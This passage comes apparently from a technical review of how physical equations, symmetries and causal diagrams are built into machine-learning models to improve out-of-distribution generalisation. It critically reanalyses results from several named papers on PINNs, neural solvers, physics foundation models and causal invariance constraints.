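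Rotation symmetry relates a molecule to rotated copies of itself, so it contains no information about how an element absent from training forms bonds. An equivariant model's error on an unfamiliar molecule will be the same at every orientation, but it may be large. An unconstrained model's error may also vary with orientation, because the limit of $2\varepsilon$ is useful only where the model is accurate.

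The symmetry could still help indirectly when a new molecule contains familiar groups of atoms at unfamiliar angles. One could measure this by repeating the leave-one-element-out tests described earlier with an equivariant potential and a matched non-equivariant one trained with rotation augmentation, then comparing their force errors on materials that contain the held-out element.

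## Physical equations in the training loss

A differential equation is much more restrictive than a rotation symmetry, because it fixes how a system changes at every point in space and time. The most common way to build one into a network is as a soft constraint, like the conservation penalty in the climate networks. The constraint's effect outside the training conditions depends on where the training procedure checks the equation.

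### How a physics-informed network learns

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) takes a position $x$ and a time $t$ and returns an estimate $\hat u(x,t)$ of some physical quantity, such as temperature. Write the known equation as $\mathcal F[u]=0$. The value of $\mathcal F[\hat u]$ at a point is the residual there, and it is zero wherever the network satisfies the equation. Training minimises

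$$\frac1{N_u}\sum_i\left|\hat u(x_i,t_i)-u_i\right|^2+\frac1{N_f}\sum_j\left|\mathcal F[\hat u](x_j,t_j)\right|^2.$$

The first sum covers the known values at the start and at the edges of the region. The second covers collocation points, which need no labels and are placed inside the region by the researcher. *On the Generalization of PINNs outside the training domain* (Bonfanti, Santana and colleagues, 2023) dates the method to the 1990s and its present name to 2017.

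Take the decay equation $u'=-u$ with $u(0)=1$, whose solution is $e^{-t}$. Place all the collocation points between 0 and 1, and consider the function

$$\hat u(t)=\begin{cases}e^{-t}, & t\le 1\\ e^{-t}+c(t-1)^2, & t>1.\end{cases}$$

The function has the right starting value and zero residual at every collocation point, so the loss is zero for any $c$. At $t=3$ the true solution is 0.05, but with $c=1$ the function gives 4.05. An extra collocation point at $t=3$ would make the loss nonzero, because the residual there is 8.

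A network with tanh units is too smooth to break away so abruptly. But training only makes the residual small, never exactly zero, and that leaves room to drift. If $r(t)$ is the residual and $\delta(t)=\hat u(t)-u(t)$ is the error, then $\delta'+\delta=r$, which gives

$$\delta(t)=e^{-t}\delta(0)+\int_0^t e^{-(t-s)}r(s)\,ds.$$

By $t=3$, any error present at $t=1$ has shrunk to 14% of its size, so almost all the error at $t=3$ comes from residuals after $t=1$, which the loss never measures. If the equation were instead a hard constraint, the model would have the form $Ae^{-t}$, and the starting value would determine $A$ and make the model correct at all times.

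This example is easy to fix, since anyone who knows the equation can place points up to $t=3$. New problems are harder if they have a viscosity, shape or starting state that nobody anticipated when training the network. Bonfanti and colleagues knew of only one error bound that applied outside the training region, and it grows exponentially with distance from the boundary.

### Extrapolation studies from 2023

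*Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Fesser, Qiu and D'Amico-Wong, 2023) trained PINNs on four equations up to $t=0.5$ and tested them up to $t=1$. The networks continued the solutions of a diffusion equation and a diffusion-reaction equation almost perfectly. They failed on Burgers' equation, in which a smooth wave steepens, and on the Allen-Cahn equation, which describes how a mixture separates. For Burgers' equation, the relative error rose from 0.0031 inside the training period to 0.5261 after it. Once the error inside the training period was close to zero, larger networks, more collocation points and longer training made no difference to the error after it.

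To find out why, Fesser and colleagues split each solution into sine waves. In the two easy equations, the waves all shrink at the same rate, so the solution keeps its shape. In the two hard ones, the relative sizes of the waves change over time. An earlier suspicion was that fast-varying waves were to blame, so the researchers constructed an equation with the solution

$$u(x,t)=e^{-t}\sum_{j=1}^K\frac{\sin jx}{j}.$$

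A larger $K$ adds faster waves but leaves their proportions fixed. Extrapolation stayed good as $K$ grew if the network was large enough, which supports the explanation that changing proportions make extrapolation fail.

I am less sure that the successes are evidence that the physics penalty helps. Between $t=0.5$ and $t=1$, the factor $e^{-t}$ falls smoothly from 0.61 to 0.37, and many smooth networks might continue such a curve about as well after training only on its values. Because the comparison is between equations, it can't show whether the penalty helped or the target was easy. Training the same network without the penalty, on values of the solution, would settle this.

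Another test varied the fluid's viscosity instead of the time. Sedykh, Podapaka and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid quantum physics-informed neural networks for simulating computational fluid dynamics*, trained an ordinary PINN on flow through a short pipe, with viscosity as an extra input set to 1, 2, 3 or 4 mm²/s.

| Viscosity (mm²/s) | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
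| Velocity error (%) | 4.7 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 5.8 | 9.4 | 12.3 | 24.6 |

The network's error rose by 3.6 percentage points between viscosities 3 and 4, inside the training range, and by only about 2.5 points per unit between 5 and 10, outside it. Sedykh and colleagues describe the decline outside the range as rapid, but the edge of the range made no visible difference. The network did poorly at high viscosities in general, including one it had trained on.

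Outside the range, the predicted flow tended to die away towards the end of the pipe. This is a known weakness of residual penalties. Fluid at rest under constant pressure satisfies the flow equations exactly, so its residual is zero. Only the inlet conditions rule out this solution, and their influence on training can be weak far from the inlet.

### From single problems to families of problems

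By 2026, researchers working on new conditions had largely stopped using a single PINN for them. *Acceleration of Modelling with Physics Informed Learning* (Teodorescu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an overview for batteries and similar devices, states that PINNs need retraining when the parameters change. It recommends operator networks, which learn a map from a whole input function, such as a battery's current over time, to the solution.

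Their battery example also shows that a low residual can be misleading. They trained two PINN designs and an operator network called PI-DeepONet to predict lithium concentration for one current profile, without any labels. Both PINNs reached a much lower loss than PI-DeepONet, yet their true error rose during training while PI-DeepONet's became very small. With 100 profiles, the PINNs failed, while PI-DeepONet was accurate on test profiles too. The test profiles came from the same random family as the training ones, so the result is evidence that PI-DeepONet learns better across a range of conditions, but only weak evidence about conditions outside that range.

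### Penalising internal features

All the penalties so far apply to the network's output. A network could satisfy them with internal features that are unrelated to the physics and stop working under new conditions. *Learning to Think in Physics* (Jia, Yin and colleagues, 2026) applies the equation to the features as well. Its method, REPA-P, is for diffusion models, which generate a physical field by starting from a random field and removing noise in many small steps.

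During training, a small decoder converts the features $h_\ell$ at a chosen layer into physical fields $z_\ell$, such as the pressure in a porous rock and the rock's permeability. The decoder uses the same weights at every grid point. The training loss is then

$$\mathcal L_{\text{data}}+c_{\text{out}}\frac{\|R(\hat x)\|^2}{2\sigma^2}+c_{\text{mid}}\frac{\|R(z_\ell)\|^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $\hat x$ is the model's output, $R$ is the residual, and $\sigma^2$ makes the penalty stricter as the noise disappears. After training, the decoder is no longer needed, so predictions cost nothing extra. The last term requires the decoded fields to obey the equation. It does not require them to be the correct fields, or the later layers to use them.

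Jia and colleagues tried four tasks, but only one had an out-of-distribution test. In that task, the model designs a structure that is as stiff as possible for a given amount of material, and the test changes where the structure is held and loaded. Compliance error measures how far the design falls short of the optimal stiffness. Adding REPA-P to four existing methods (PG-Diffusion, DiffusionPDE, CoCoGen and PIDM) reduced this error by 36 to 49% under unseen conditions.

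PIDM is the most useful baseline because it already penalises the output. The table shows its compliance error, in per cent, with the extra penalty at different depths in the network, which runs from the encoder through a narrow bottleneck to the decoder blocks.

| Position of the extra penalty | Seen conditions | Unseen conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None (PIDM) | 9.24 | 7.93 |
| Encoder | 4.17 | 9.07 |
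| Bottleneck | 7.21 | 5.05 |
| Decoder | 8.67 | 10.02 |
| Output | 7.47 | 7.98 |
| Reported as REPA-P | 4.17 | 5.05 |

The last row matches the encoder version under seen conditions and the bottleneck version under unseen ones, but no single position achieved both. Someone choosing by in-distribution error would have picked the encoder version, which did worse than PIDM under unseen conditions.

The bottleneck version still reduced the error by 2.0 percentage points under seen conditions and by 2.9 under unseen ones, while a further penalty on the output gave no gain under unseen conditions. This is some support for constraining features instead of outputs. However, the final designs' residuals hardly changed, falling from 0.0051 to 0.0049 under unseen conditions, so the gain is not explained by the outputs satisfying the equation better.

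The shift was also mild, since three of the four baselines, including PIDM, had lower error under the unseen conditions than under the seen ones. A harder shift would be a better test, and so would a placebo that attached the same decoders to a wrong equation. If the placebo worked as well as the correct equation, the benefit would come from having an extra training signal in the middle of the network, regardless of whether the equation was right.

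### Solving the equation again in each new scenario

Wei, Ooi and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Neural Physics Solvers*, move the equation from training to use. Their method, NOVA, trains a network on examples for a few passes through the data and then freezes everything except the last layer. For each new scenario, it computes fresh weights $\theta$ for that layer from

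$$\min_\theta\ \|A\theta-b\|^2+\lambda\|\theta\|^2,$$

where the rows of $A$ and $b$ express the equation, the edge conditions and the starting state at points inside the new scenario. This needs no labels from the new scenario. A linear equation takes one calculation, and a nonlinear one takes several repetitions.

The decay equation shows how this works. Suppose the frozen features are $1$, $e^{-t}$ and $e^{-2t}$, so that

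$$\hat u=\theta_0+\theta_1e^{-t}+\theta_2e^{-2t}.$$

Then $\hat u'+\hat u=\theta_0-\theta_2e^{-2t}$. If this is zero at two times, both $\theta_0$ and $\theta_2$ must be zero, and the starting value gives $\theta_1=1$. If the equation in the new scenario is $u'=-2u$, the same calculation gives $\hat u=e^{-2t}$. The small $\lambda$ term shifts these weights slightly. The features only have to be able to represent the new solution.

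NOVA also searches 200 network designs and keeps the one that performs best on validation problems after this refitting. The table compares NOVA's root-mean-square errors with those of networks trained only on data. FNO is a standard operator network, and the searched U-Net is an image-processing network whose design Wei and colleagues also optimised.

| System and shift | Baseline | Baseline error, familiar → new | NOVA error, familiar → new |
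|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-reaction: random starting states → geometric patterns | FNO | 0.0081 → 0.79 | 0.0029 → 0.0046 |
| Fluid flow: 1–3 inlets → 4 inlets | Searched U-Net | 0.21 → 0.51 | 0.044 → 0.095 |
| Heat: new heat source, case 1 | Searched U-Net | 0.15 → 0.97 | 0.0030 → 0.030 |
| Heat: new heat source, case 2 | Searched U-Net | 0.15 → 0.45 | 0.0030 → 0.0026 |
| Heat: new heat source, case 3 | Searched U-Net | 0.15 → 0.62 | 0.0030 → 0.0046 |

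Across the out-of-distribution comparisons, NOVA's error was on average about 99 times lower than the baseline's, with a range from 5.4 times for fluid flow to 173 times for one heat source. For fluid flow, NOVA was already 4.8 times more accurate on familiar shapes, and both models' errors roughly doubled on the new one, so nearly all of NOVA's advantage there was general accuracy. The diffusion-reaction result is much stronger evidence that NOVA generalises better, because FNO's error rose almost a hundredfold under the shift and NOVA's rose by about 60%.

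Wei and colleagues credit both the physics-aligned features and the refitting. Their own controls on the diffusion-reaction task suggest that the refitting did most of the work:

| Network design | Last layer | Familiar | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOVA's choice | Trained on data | 0.052 | 0.31 |
| NOVA's choice | Refitted to the equation | 0.0029 | 0.0046 |
| Lowest training loss | Trained on data | 0.025 | 0.39 |
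| Lowest training loss | Refitted to the equation | 0.021 | 0.0092 |

Refitting reduced the out-of-distribution error 67-fold with NOVA's own design and 42-fold with the other design. Choosing the better design reduced it only by a further factor of two. Without refitting, the features NOVA selected did about as badly in the new scenarios as those of an ordinary network. Refitting random features would show how much the learned features contribute.

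NOVA therefore partly solves the new problem as a conventional numerical solver would, using learned building blocks, so it does not extrapolate in the same sense as its baselines. This is a good way to use knowledge, but it requires the exact equation for the new scenario. It has no obvious counterpart for tissue images, or for storms that no one can describe with a usable equation.

Fesser and colleagues had found a weaker version of the same effect. They trained a network on several viscosities of Burgers' equation and then retrained only its last layer for a new viscosity. Neither stage used points after $t=0.5$, but the error at those later times fell by an average of 51%. The lack of later points in retraining may explain why the gain was so much smaller than NOVA's.

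### Finding a radio jammer when the walls change

In radio localisation, the known law holds for only some of the data, unlike in the examples so far, where one equation governs the whole problem. In *Physics-Informed Domain-Invariant Feature Learning*, Raichur, Heublein and colleagues (2026) try to find the direction of a transmitter that jams satellite navigation. Their receiver has four antennas in a square with 9 cm sides. The domains are real measurements in an industrial hall with one, two, three or four walls between the jammer and the receiver.

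A radio wave reaches the four antennas at slightly different points in its cycle. If $\mathbf u$ is a unit vector towards the source, $\mathbf r_i$ is the position of antenna $i$ and $w$ is the wavelength, the phase difference from antenna 1 is

$$\Delta\phi_i=\frac{2\pi}{w}\,\mathbf u\cdot(\mathbf r_i-\mathbf r_1).$$

The wavelength here is 19 cm. The phase difference between two neighbouring antennas is about 170° for a wave arriving along the line between them and about 85° for a wave at 60° to that line. Walls do not change these values as long as the direct wave dominates, but reflections change them by adding waves from other directions.

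The phase loss uses this formula to convert the network's predicted direction and the true one into phase differences, and penalises the squared gap between them. Raichur and colleagues apply it only to samples that probably have a clear line of sight. An unsupervised method sorts the samples into two groups by signal statistics, and the loss uses those with a line-of-sight probability above 0.9. The idea is that the link between phase and direction is the same in every domain for these samples, so giving them extra weight should encourage features that remain valid when the walls change.

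But the loss compares phase differences computed from the predicted and true directions, and never uses the phases that the antennas measured. Like the ordinary loss for direction, it is zero when the predicted direction is right. The physics therefore changes how much different errors count, but doesn't check whether a prediction fits the measured signal. This makes it a much weaker constraint than a residual, which needs no labels.

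The experiment trained one network on the four domains in order, from one wall to four, mixing a small store of earlier examples into later training. It then tested the network in all four domains. The closest unconstrained comparison is the same network with the same store but no phase loss. The table gives the errors in horizontal direction, in degrees, with means and variances calculated from the four errors.

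| Stored examples | Phase loss | 1 wall | 2 walls | 3 walls | 4 walls | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 32.7 | 31.1 | 34.3 | 6.0 | 26.0 | 135 |
| 100 | Yes | 26.7 | 27.3 | 23.8 | 6.0 | 21.0 | 76 |
| 1,000 | No | 20.0 | 17.6 | 21.6 | 6.1 | 16.3 | 37 |
| 1,000 | Yes | 16.1 | 15.4 | 16.4 | 6.0 | 13.5 | 19 |

Raichur and colleagues do not report the variance across domains, but the phase loss reduced it along with the mean error. Most of that variance comes from the gap between the four-wall setting, which the network had just trained on, and the three older settings, so the reduction mainly means that the network forgot less. With 100 stored examples, the phase loss slightly raised the variance among the three older settings, from 1.7 to 2.4.

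Every wall setting appeared in training, so this did not test generalisation to a new environment. Such a test is needed because, in another of their experiments, a network trained only with four walls had an error of 6.7° in that setting and 54 to 75° in the other three.

The comparison does not fully isolate the phase loss either. With four walls, almost no sample had a clear line of sight, and training became unstable. Raichur and colleagues stabilised it by including at least five stored line-of-sight samples in every batch. Those samples came from earlier domains, so they could have reduced forgetting even without the phase loss. A fairer comparison would train the model without the phase loss on the same batches.

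The gains are also smaller against stronger alternatives. Elastic weight consolidation, which protects the parameters that mattered most in earlier domains, had mean errors of 22.9° and 14.6° with the two store sizes, so the phase loss was better by only one or two degrees. The phase loss also had a larger error in vertical direction with 100 stored examples, 3.9° compared with 3.4° for the twin. With so few examples, the result depended heavily on the penalty's weight, and a weight of 1 did worse than weights of 0.1 to 0.3.

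Another radio study reports a larger benefit, though mostly in reducing the amount of data a model needs. Kim, Saad and Calin (2025), in *Efficient Domain Generalization in Wireless Networks with Scarce Multi-Modal Data*, penalise predictions of signal strength that break the laws of radio propagation. In simulated streets, their model needed 13% of the data to match a baseline without the penalty. They prove that ruling out unphysical models reduces the number of examples needed, but the theorem assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution.

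### What average scores hide in physics foundation models

Physics foundation models learn from simulations of many different equations, in the hope that varied training data will replace specific knowledge. *Towards a Physics Foundation Model* (2025) introduces one such model, GPhyT. Its predictions for unfamiliar systems are plausible but less accurate, and the paper presents them as emergent generalisation.

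Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, tested five models (GPhyT, DPOT, MORPH, MPP and Poseidon) on eight equations. For each equation, they built 25 test regimes by combining five levels of complexity in the starting state with five time gaps between frames, and they trained the models on three of the 25. They trained one version of each model from scratch and further trained three pretrained sizes, using the same data for all four.

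Errors varied greatly between equations, even in the three familiar regimes, and an average over equations would hide this. The median relative error was 0.011 on Fisher-KPP, an equation for spreading populations. On the wave equation, one version of MORPH had an error of 1.33, which is worse than predicting zero everywhere (an error of 1).

An average over shifts doesn't show which change caused the errors. Chu and colleagues divide each model's error in a new regime by its error in the familiar regimes. When the time gap left the training range, this ratio had a median of 1.9 but a mean of 4.8, because a minority of severe failures raised the mean. On the wave equation, the ratio was about nine. Starting states outside the training range, whether simpler or more complex, raised the error less, with a median ratio of 1.3. Missing information is unlikely to explain the failures on new time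 gaps, since the equation is the same whatever the gap and the models received five frames from which to work out the speed of change.

The ratios can also be misleading. Training on more complex examples slightly reduced the average error in every group of regimes, for instance from 0.436 to 0.424 for unfamiliar time gaps. Yet the average ratio for those gaps rose from 4.33 to 4.98. Chu and colleagues take this as a sign that richer data does not close the robustness gap. I would give more weight to the errors, because a ratio becomes large whenever the error on familiar regimes is tiny. Dividing one average error by the other gives only about 1.8 with the simpler training data and 1.9 with the more complex data.

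Single-step scores don't show how errors grow. Poseidon had the highest average error on the first predicted frame (0.072), but its average error over ten frames was only 2.1 times as large, compared with 9.1 times for MORPH. Across all models and equations, first-frame error had almost no correlation with this growth.

Pretraining did not replace knowledge of the particular equation. Pretrained networks had a higher error than untrained networks of the same size in 15 of the 40 combinations of model and equation. Pretraining reduced Poseidon's error by 38% on one equation but tripled it on Fisher-KPP, where errors were already small. The largest of the three pretrained versions performed best in 23 of the 40 combinations.

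The benchmark does not include a model with the equation built in. Adding one that refits its last layer, as NOVA does, would show whether explicit knowledge removes the failures on the wave equation or only lowers the error where these models already do well.

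## Causal diagrams as independence constraints on features

A causal diagram uses arrows to show which variables directly affect others. It contains much less information than a physical equation, but people can often draw one for a photograph or a product review, where no equation is available. The diagram implies that certain variables are statistically independent, and a designer can require a model's features to be independent in the same way.

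### One image task, two diagrams

Suppose a model classifies the bird in a photograph as a waterbird or a landbird. Let $Y$ be the label, $X_c$ the bird's appearance and $A$ the background, either water or land. The background is a nuisance attribute because it affects the image but not whether the bird is a waterbird. The kind of bird determines its appearance, so the diagram contains $Y\to X_c$.

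We find the independences by tracing the paths between $X_c$ and $A$, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A path normally carries a statistical association, and comparing only examples with the same value of a variable along the path blocks it. The exception is a collider, a variable with two arrows on the path pointing into it, which blocks the path by default. Comparing only examples with the same value of the collider opens the path. These rules are called d-separation.

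In the first diagram, someone chooses each background by tossing a coin. The only path from appearance to background, $X_c\to\text{image}\leftarrow A$, runs through the image, which is a collider. Appearance is therefore independent of background, both overall ($X_c\perp A$) and among birds with the same label ($X_c\perp A\mid Y$).

In the second diagram, the photographer's location affects both the kind of bird and the background. This adds the path

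$$X_c\leftarrow Y\leftarrow\text{location}\to A,$$

which is open, so $X_c\perp A$ no longer holds. Comparing only birds with the same label blocks it, so $X_c\perp A\mid Y$ still does.

For example, suppose half the photographs come from the coast and half from inland. On the coast, 90% of the birds are waterbirds and, independently, 90% of the backgrounds show water. Inland, both figures are 10%. Webbed feet are visible in 80% of waterbird photographs and 10% of landbird photographs. Webbed feet are therefore visible in 67% of all photographs with water backgrounds and 23% of those with land backgrounds. A model whose features had to be independent of the background could not use webbed feet directly as a feature, although they are a good clue to the type of bird everywhere.

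The direction of the arrow between appearance and label also matters. Suppose the label is a volunteer's opinion, based on the bird's appearance, and volunteers at the coast say "waterbird" more readily. The path becomes $X_c\to Y\leftarrow\text{location}\to A$, which makes the label a collider. Suppose also that webbed feet are visible in half the birds everywhere, and that all coastal photographs, and no others, show water. Volunteers label 90% of the birds with visible webbed feet as waterbirds, along with 50% of the other birds at the coast and 10% of the other birds inland.

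| Diagram | Webbed feet visible, all photographs (water / land) | Webbed feet visible, photographs labelled "waterbird" (water / land) | Valid constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random background | 45% / 45% | 80% / 80% | Either |
| Common cause, bird determines appearance | 67% / 23% | 80% / 80% | Only within each label |
| Common cause, appearance determines label | 50% / 50% | 64% / 90% | Only without conditioning on the label |

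Designers usually impose the independence as a soft constraint. For two backgrounds, the version within each label adds

$$\lambda\sum_y\text{MMD}\bigl(P(\varphi\mid A=0,Y=y),\,P(\varphi\mid A=1,Y=y)\bigr)$$

to the training loss. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, is a distance between distributions that is zero when they are identical. The unconditional version compares the two backgrounds without separating the labels. Both require someone to record the background during training, but not when the model is in use.

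### Why one constraint does not fit every shift

*Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) works out the constraint for four relations between attribute and label. One of them is selection, where the way people collect the data favours certain combinations of attribute and label. For example, a film dataset might include horror films only if they are excellent.

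| Relation between attribute and label | Appearance determines label | Label determines appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Either constraint | Either constraint |
| Label affects attribute | Within each label | Within each label |
| Common cause | Unconditional | Within each label |
| Selection | Within each label | Within each label |

If the objects themselves differ between domains, the comparison must also stay within each domain.

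Kaur and colleagues prove that no single constraint is valid for all four relations, so any method that always uses the same one must fail on some dataset. Their theorem concerns the middle column. In the last column, where the label determines the appearance, comparing within each label is valid in every row, so a fixed constraint can work. Satisfying the right constraint is necessary but not sufficient for equal error in every domain.

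The paper's method, CACM, requires the user to specify how each attribute relates to the label, then applies the corresponding penalty. The tests used handwritten digits, photographs of toys (the small NORB dataset) and Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In each dataset, one attribute depended on the label; in Waterbirds, 95% of training birds had the matching background. A second attribute varied independently of the label, and a combined test shifted both attributes.

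The table gives percentage accuracy in the new domain. For Waterbirds, this is accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. The two matching methods use MMD to align features across domains, either overall or within each label.

| Shift | Ordinary training | Matching overall | Matching within labels | Best of 15 alternatives | CACM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: colour | 30.9 | 29.7 | 29.4 | 50.0 | 70.4 |
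| Digits: rotation | 61.9 | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 62.4 |
| Digits: both | 25.2 | 24.1 | 32.2 | 49.3 | 54.1 |
| Toys: lighting | 65.5 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 66.7 | 85.4 |
| Toys: viewing angle | 78.6 | 76.7 | 76.9 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| Toys: both | 64.0 | 62.5 | 61.0 | 64.2 | 69.6 |
| Birds: background | 66.0 | 68.1 | 77.0 | 78.5 | 84.5 |
| Birds: background and weather | 37.0 | 45.2 | 52.3 | 64.7 | 70.5 |

CACM's advantage is large when an attribute depends on the label. When only an independent attribute shifts, CACM does about as well as the best alternative, and on digits ordinary training scores within a point of it.

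Part of CACM's advantage comes from extra information. In the digit and toy tests, it received the colour or lighting of each training image, and the other methods did not. For the combined bird test, Kaur and colleagues also ran the other methods with domains defined by both background and weather. The best of them reached 57.7%, still well below CACM's 70.5%.

The test with only the bird background gave every method the same information. The domains were the backgrounds, so matching within labels should have imposed the same independence as CACM, yet it scored 7.5 points lower. Something other than the choice of constraint must explain that gap. Two adversarial methods, which train the features to confuse a classifier that predicts the domain, also ranked in the opposite order to the one the theory predicts. The unconditional version reached 78.5%, while the version applied within labels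 reached 69.9%.

Kaur and colleagues also chose every method's settings using validation data from the test distribution, which the protocol given earlier forbids. Their image tests covered only two of the four relations. They tested common causes and selection on synthetic data. There, as the theory predicts, the unconditional constraint did better with a common cause, and the constraint within labels did better with selection.

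### Changing the sentiment of a review

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from a stricter requirement. Let $X(z)$ be the text that someone would have written if the nuisance attribute had been $z$, with everything else unchanged. A model is counterfactually invariant if

$$f(X(z))=f(X(z'))$$

for all values $z$ and $z'$. Nobody observes both versions of a naturally written text, so this is impossible to check directly. But it implies an independence that ordinary data can test, and the diagram determines which one. If the label influences the text, the prediction must be independent of the attribute within each label. If the text influences the label and a common cause links the label to the attribute, the independence is unconditional.

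They tested this on Amazon reviews with BERT, a pretrained language model, using sentiment as the nuisance attribute. One task was to predict whether readers had found a review helpful, so the text came before the label. The other was to predict whether the product carried the tag "Clothing", so the product came before the text. In training, the label matched sentiment in 30% of reviews (helpful with positive, for example), and in the tests this share rose to as much as 80%. On the helpfulness task, the unconstrained model then did worse than chance.

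In both tasks, the penalty that matched the diagram gave the best accuracy under the shift, with some loss of accuracy in-distribution. The researchers also swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews and measured how much the predictions changed. On the clothing task, the incorrect, unconditional penalty made the model more sensitive to these swaps. This is good evidence that the content of the constraint matters, because the wrong penalty has almost the same form and so serves as a control. However, the researchers created the associations themselves, by subsampling the reviews or by changing the number of votes that counted as helpful.

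Veitch and colleagues also prove that the best invariant model in training remains the best invariant model in a new domain. The result requires the causal relations and the label frequencies to stay the same, and tasks where the text influences the label need further assumptions. A model that is not invariant may still do better. For instance, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which is more helpful. An invariant model has to ignore this effect of sentiment even if it is useful for prediction in every domain.

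### When the background helps

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, measured what a model loses by ignoring the background. They pasted objects onto backgrounds so that each class usually appeared on its own colour or scene. In one test they paired objects and backgrounds at random, and in the other they kept the usual background but blurred or otherwise corrupted the object.

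The table shows percentage accuracy for ordinary training, three methods meant to find causal features, and a form of augmentation. Group DRO minimises the error on whichever training group has the highest error.

| Method | Colours: random background | Colours: corrupted object | Scenes: random background | Scenes: corrupted object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 29.1 | 95.2 | 35.4 | 71.9 |
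| IRM | 31.7 | 94.2 | 34.3 | 71.0 |
| V-REx | 36.4 | 92.7 | 35.4 | 71.3 |
| Group DRO | 40.9 | 90.6 | 34.2 | 68.2 |
| Augmentation | 43.0 | 92.0 | 36.8 | 73.9 |

With coloured backgrounds, the three causal methods did better on the first test and worse on the second. With scenes, they gained nothing on the first test and still lost accuracy on the second. Across 170 trained models per dataset, the correlation between accuracy on the two tests was −0.94 for colours and −0.88 for scenes.

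These methods look for stable features in the data rather than taking a constraint from a diagram, but a correct constraint against using the background would face the same trade-off. The background does not cause the object's class in either test, but it is useful evidence when the object is hard to see, as long as objects appear against their usual backgrounds. The augmentation trained the model on objects with random backgrounds and on backgrounds alone, so that it learned to recognise each separately. It improved both scores for scenes, although Ying and colleagues chose its settings using the two OOD tests.

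### What source data and a diagram can determine

Whether to use an unstable feature depends on what will change in the new domain. *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2023) represents these changes with a selection diagram, which is a causal diagram with a mark on each variable whose mechanism may differ between two domains. A feature is transportable if the selection diagram and the source data together determine the probability of the label given that feature in the new domain.

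An invented medical example shows how this can work when no source domain matches the target. A model predicts disease $y$ from a patient's age $x$ and a scan result $t$. Age affects the risk of disease, and disease affects the scan. The new hospital has the same risk at each age as hospital 1 and the same scanner as hospital 2. Its probability of disease is therefore

$$P^*(y\mid x,t)=\frac{P_1(y\mid x)\,P_2(t\mid y,x)}{\sum_{y'}P_1(y'\mid x)\,P_2(t\mid y',x)}.$$

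Suppose 20% of older patients have the disease at hospital 1 and 50% at hospital 2. The scanner at hospital 1 is positive for 60% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, while the scanner at hospital 2 is positive for 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. After a positive scan, an older patient's probability of disease is 33% at hospital 1 and 90% at hospital 2. At the new hospital, which has hospital 1's disease rate and hospital 2's scanner, it is $0.18/(0.18+0.08)$, or 69%. A method that kept only features with the same relation to disease in both hospitals would reject both age and the scan, although the two together give the right answer.

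In a simulation by Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, ordinary training on pooled data did only slightly better than guessing in the new domain. A model restricted to the best invariant feature did better, and one that combined the sources according to the diagram did better still once it had enough data. That model was given the correct diagram, so the result shows how much domain knowledge helps when it is correct.

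Summarising the inputs can make a stable relation unusable. Suppose that in every domain, patients with only a fever have a 10% chance of disease and patients with only a rash have a 90% chance. A feature that counts symptoms equals 1 for both groups. The chance of disease given a count of 1 depends on how common each group is in the new domain, which source data cannot determine.

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim also consider the case where the diagram is unknown. They assume that all domains share one diagram, that any mechanism that is the same in all the sources is also the same in the target, and that no invariance in the sources is a coincidence. A feature is then transportable exactly when its relation to the label is the same in every source. This justifies looking for invariant features, but it rules out combinations like the one in the hospital example.

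### Feedback loops in a simulated epidemic

The diagrams so far contain no loops, but many systems have feedback. In an epidemic, more infected people cause more infections, which leave fewer people to infect. Martin and Kinney (2023), in *Loop Polarity Analysis to Avoid Underspecification in Deep Learning*, build such knowledge into features directly, without an independence constraint. They simulated epidemics in which the number of infected people $I$ changes at the rate

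$$\dot I=\frac{\beta IS}{N}-\gamma I-\mu I,$$

where $S$ is the number of susceptible people, $N$ is the population, and $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\mu$ set the rates of contact, recovery and death. Write $I_0$, $I_1$ and $I_2$ for the numbers infected at three successive times. The network had to predict the sign of

$$\frac{I_2-2I_1+I_0}{I_2-I_0},$$

which is positive when a rise or fall in infections is speeding up. One network received the numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people at the three times. The other received six signs, which showed whether flows such as new infections and recoveries were growing or shrinking. The test epidemics typically had about three times as much contact as the training epidemics and much slower recovery.

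The network with feedback features was right 74.5% of the time on the new epidemics, against 49.7% for the network with raw counts. Always predicting a negative sign would have scored about 51.6%. The raw counts include all three values of $I$, so the formula above gives the correct answer from them every time. The raw-count network failed to learn this rule, and its training accuracy was much lower than the other network's. The feedback features also depend on the hidden contact, recovery and death rates, which the raw-count network never received. The result shows that these features made the task easier to learn, but it is weak evidence that they made the network more robust to the shift.

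### When the diagram is wrong or unknown

People seldom know the true diagram, which is an obvious objection to all these methods. Kaur and colleagues reply that their method needs only the relation between each recorded attribute and the label, which is often clear from how people collected the data. They also measured the effect of assuming a wrong relation. In the toy photographs, lighting depends on the label and the domains contain different toys, so the correct comparison is within each label and domain.

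| Constraint on features and lighting | Accuracy in new domain |
|---|---|
| None | 65.5% |
| Independent overall | 72.7% |
| Independent within each domain | 76.2% |
| Independent within each label | 79.7% |
| Independent within each label and domain | 85.4% |

All three wrong constraints beat ordinary training, so even a wrong diagram helped. However, the researchers had tuned each penalty's strength on data from the test distribution. When they strengthened the wrong constraint that applies within each domain, accuracy fell below 40%, while the correct constraint worked about equally well at every strength tried. Someone without test-domain data could easily choose a harmful strength. Comparing several strengths on a held-out training domain might reveal the problem, if the attribute's relation to the label differs enough there.

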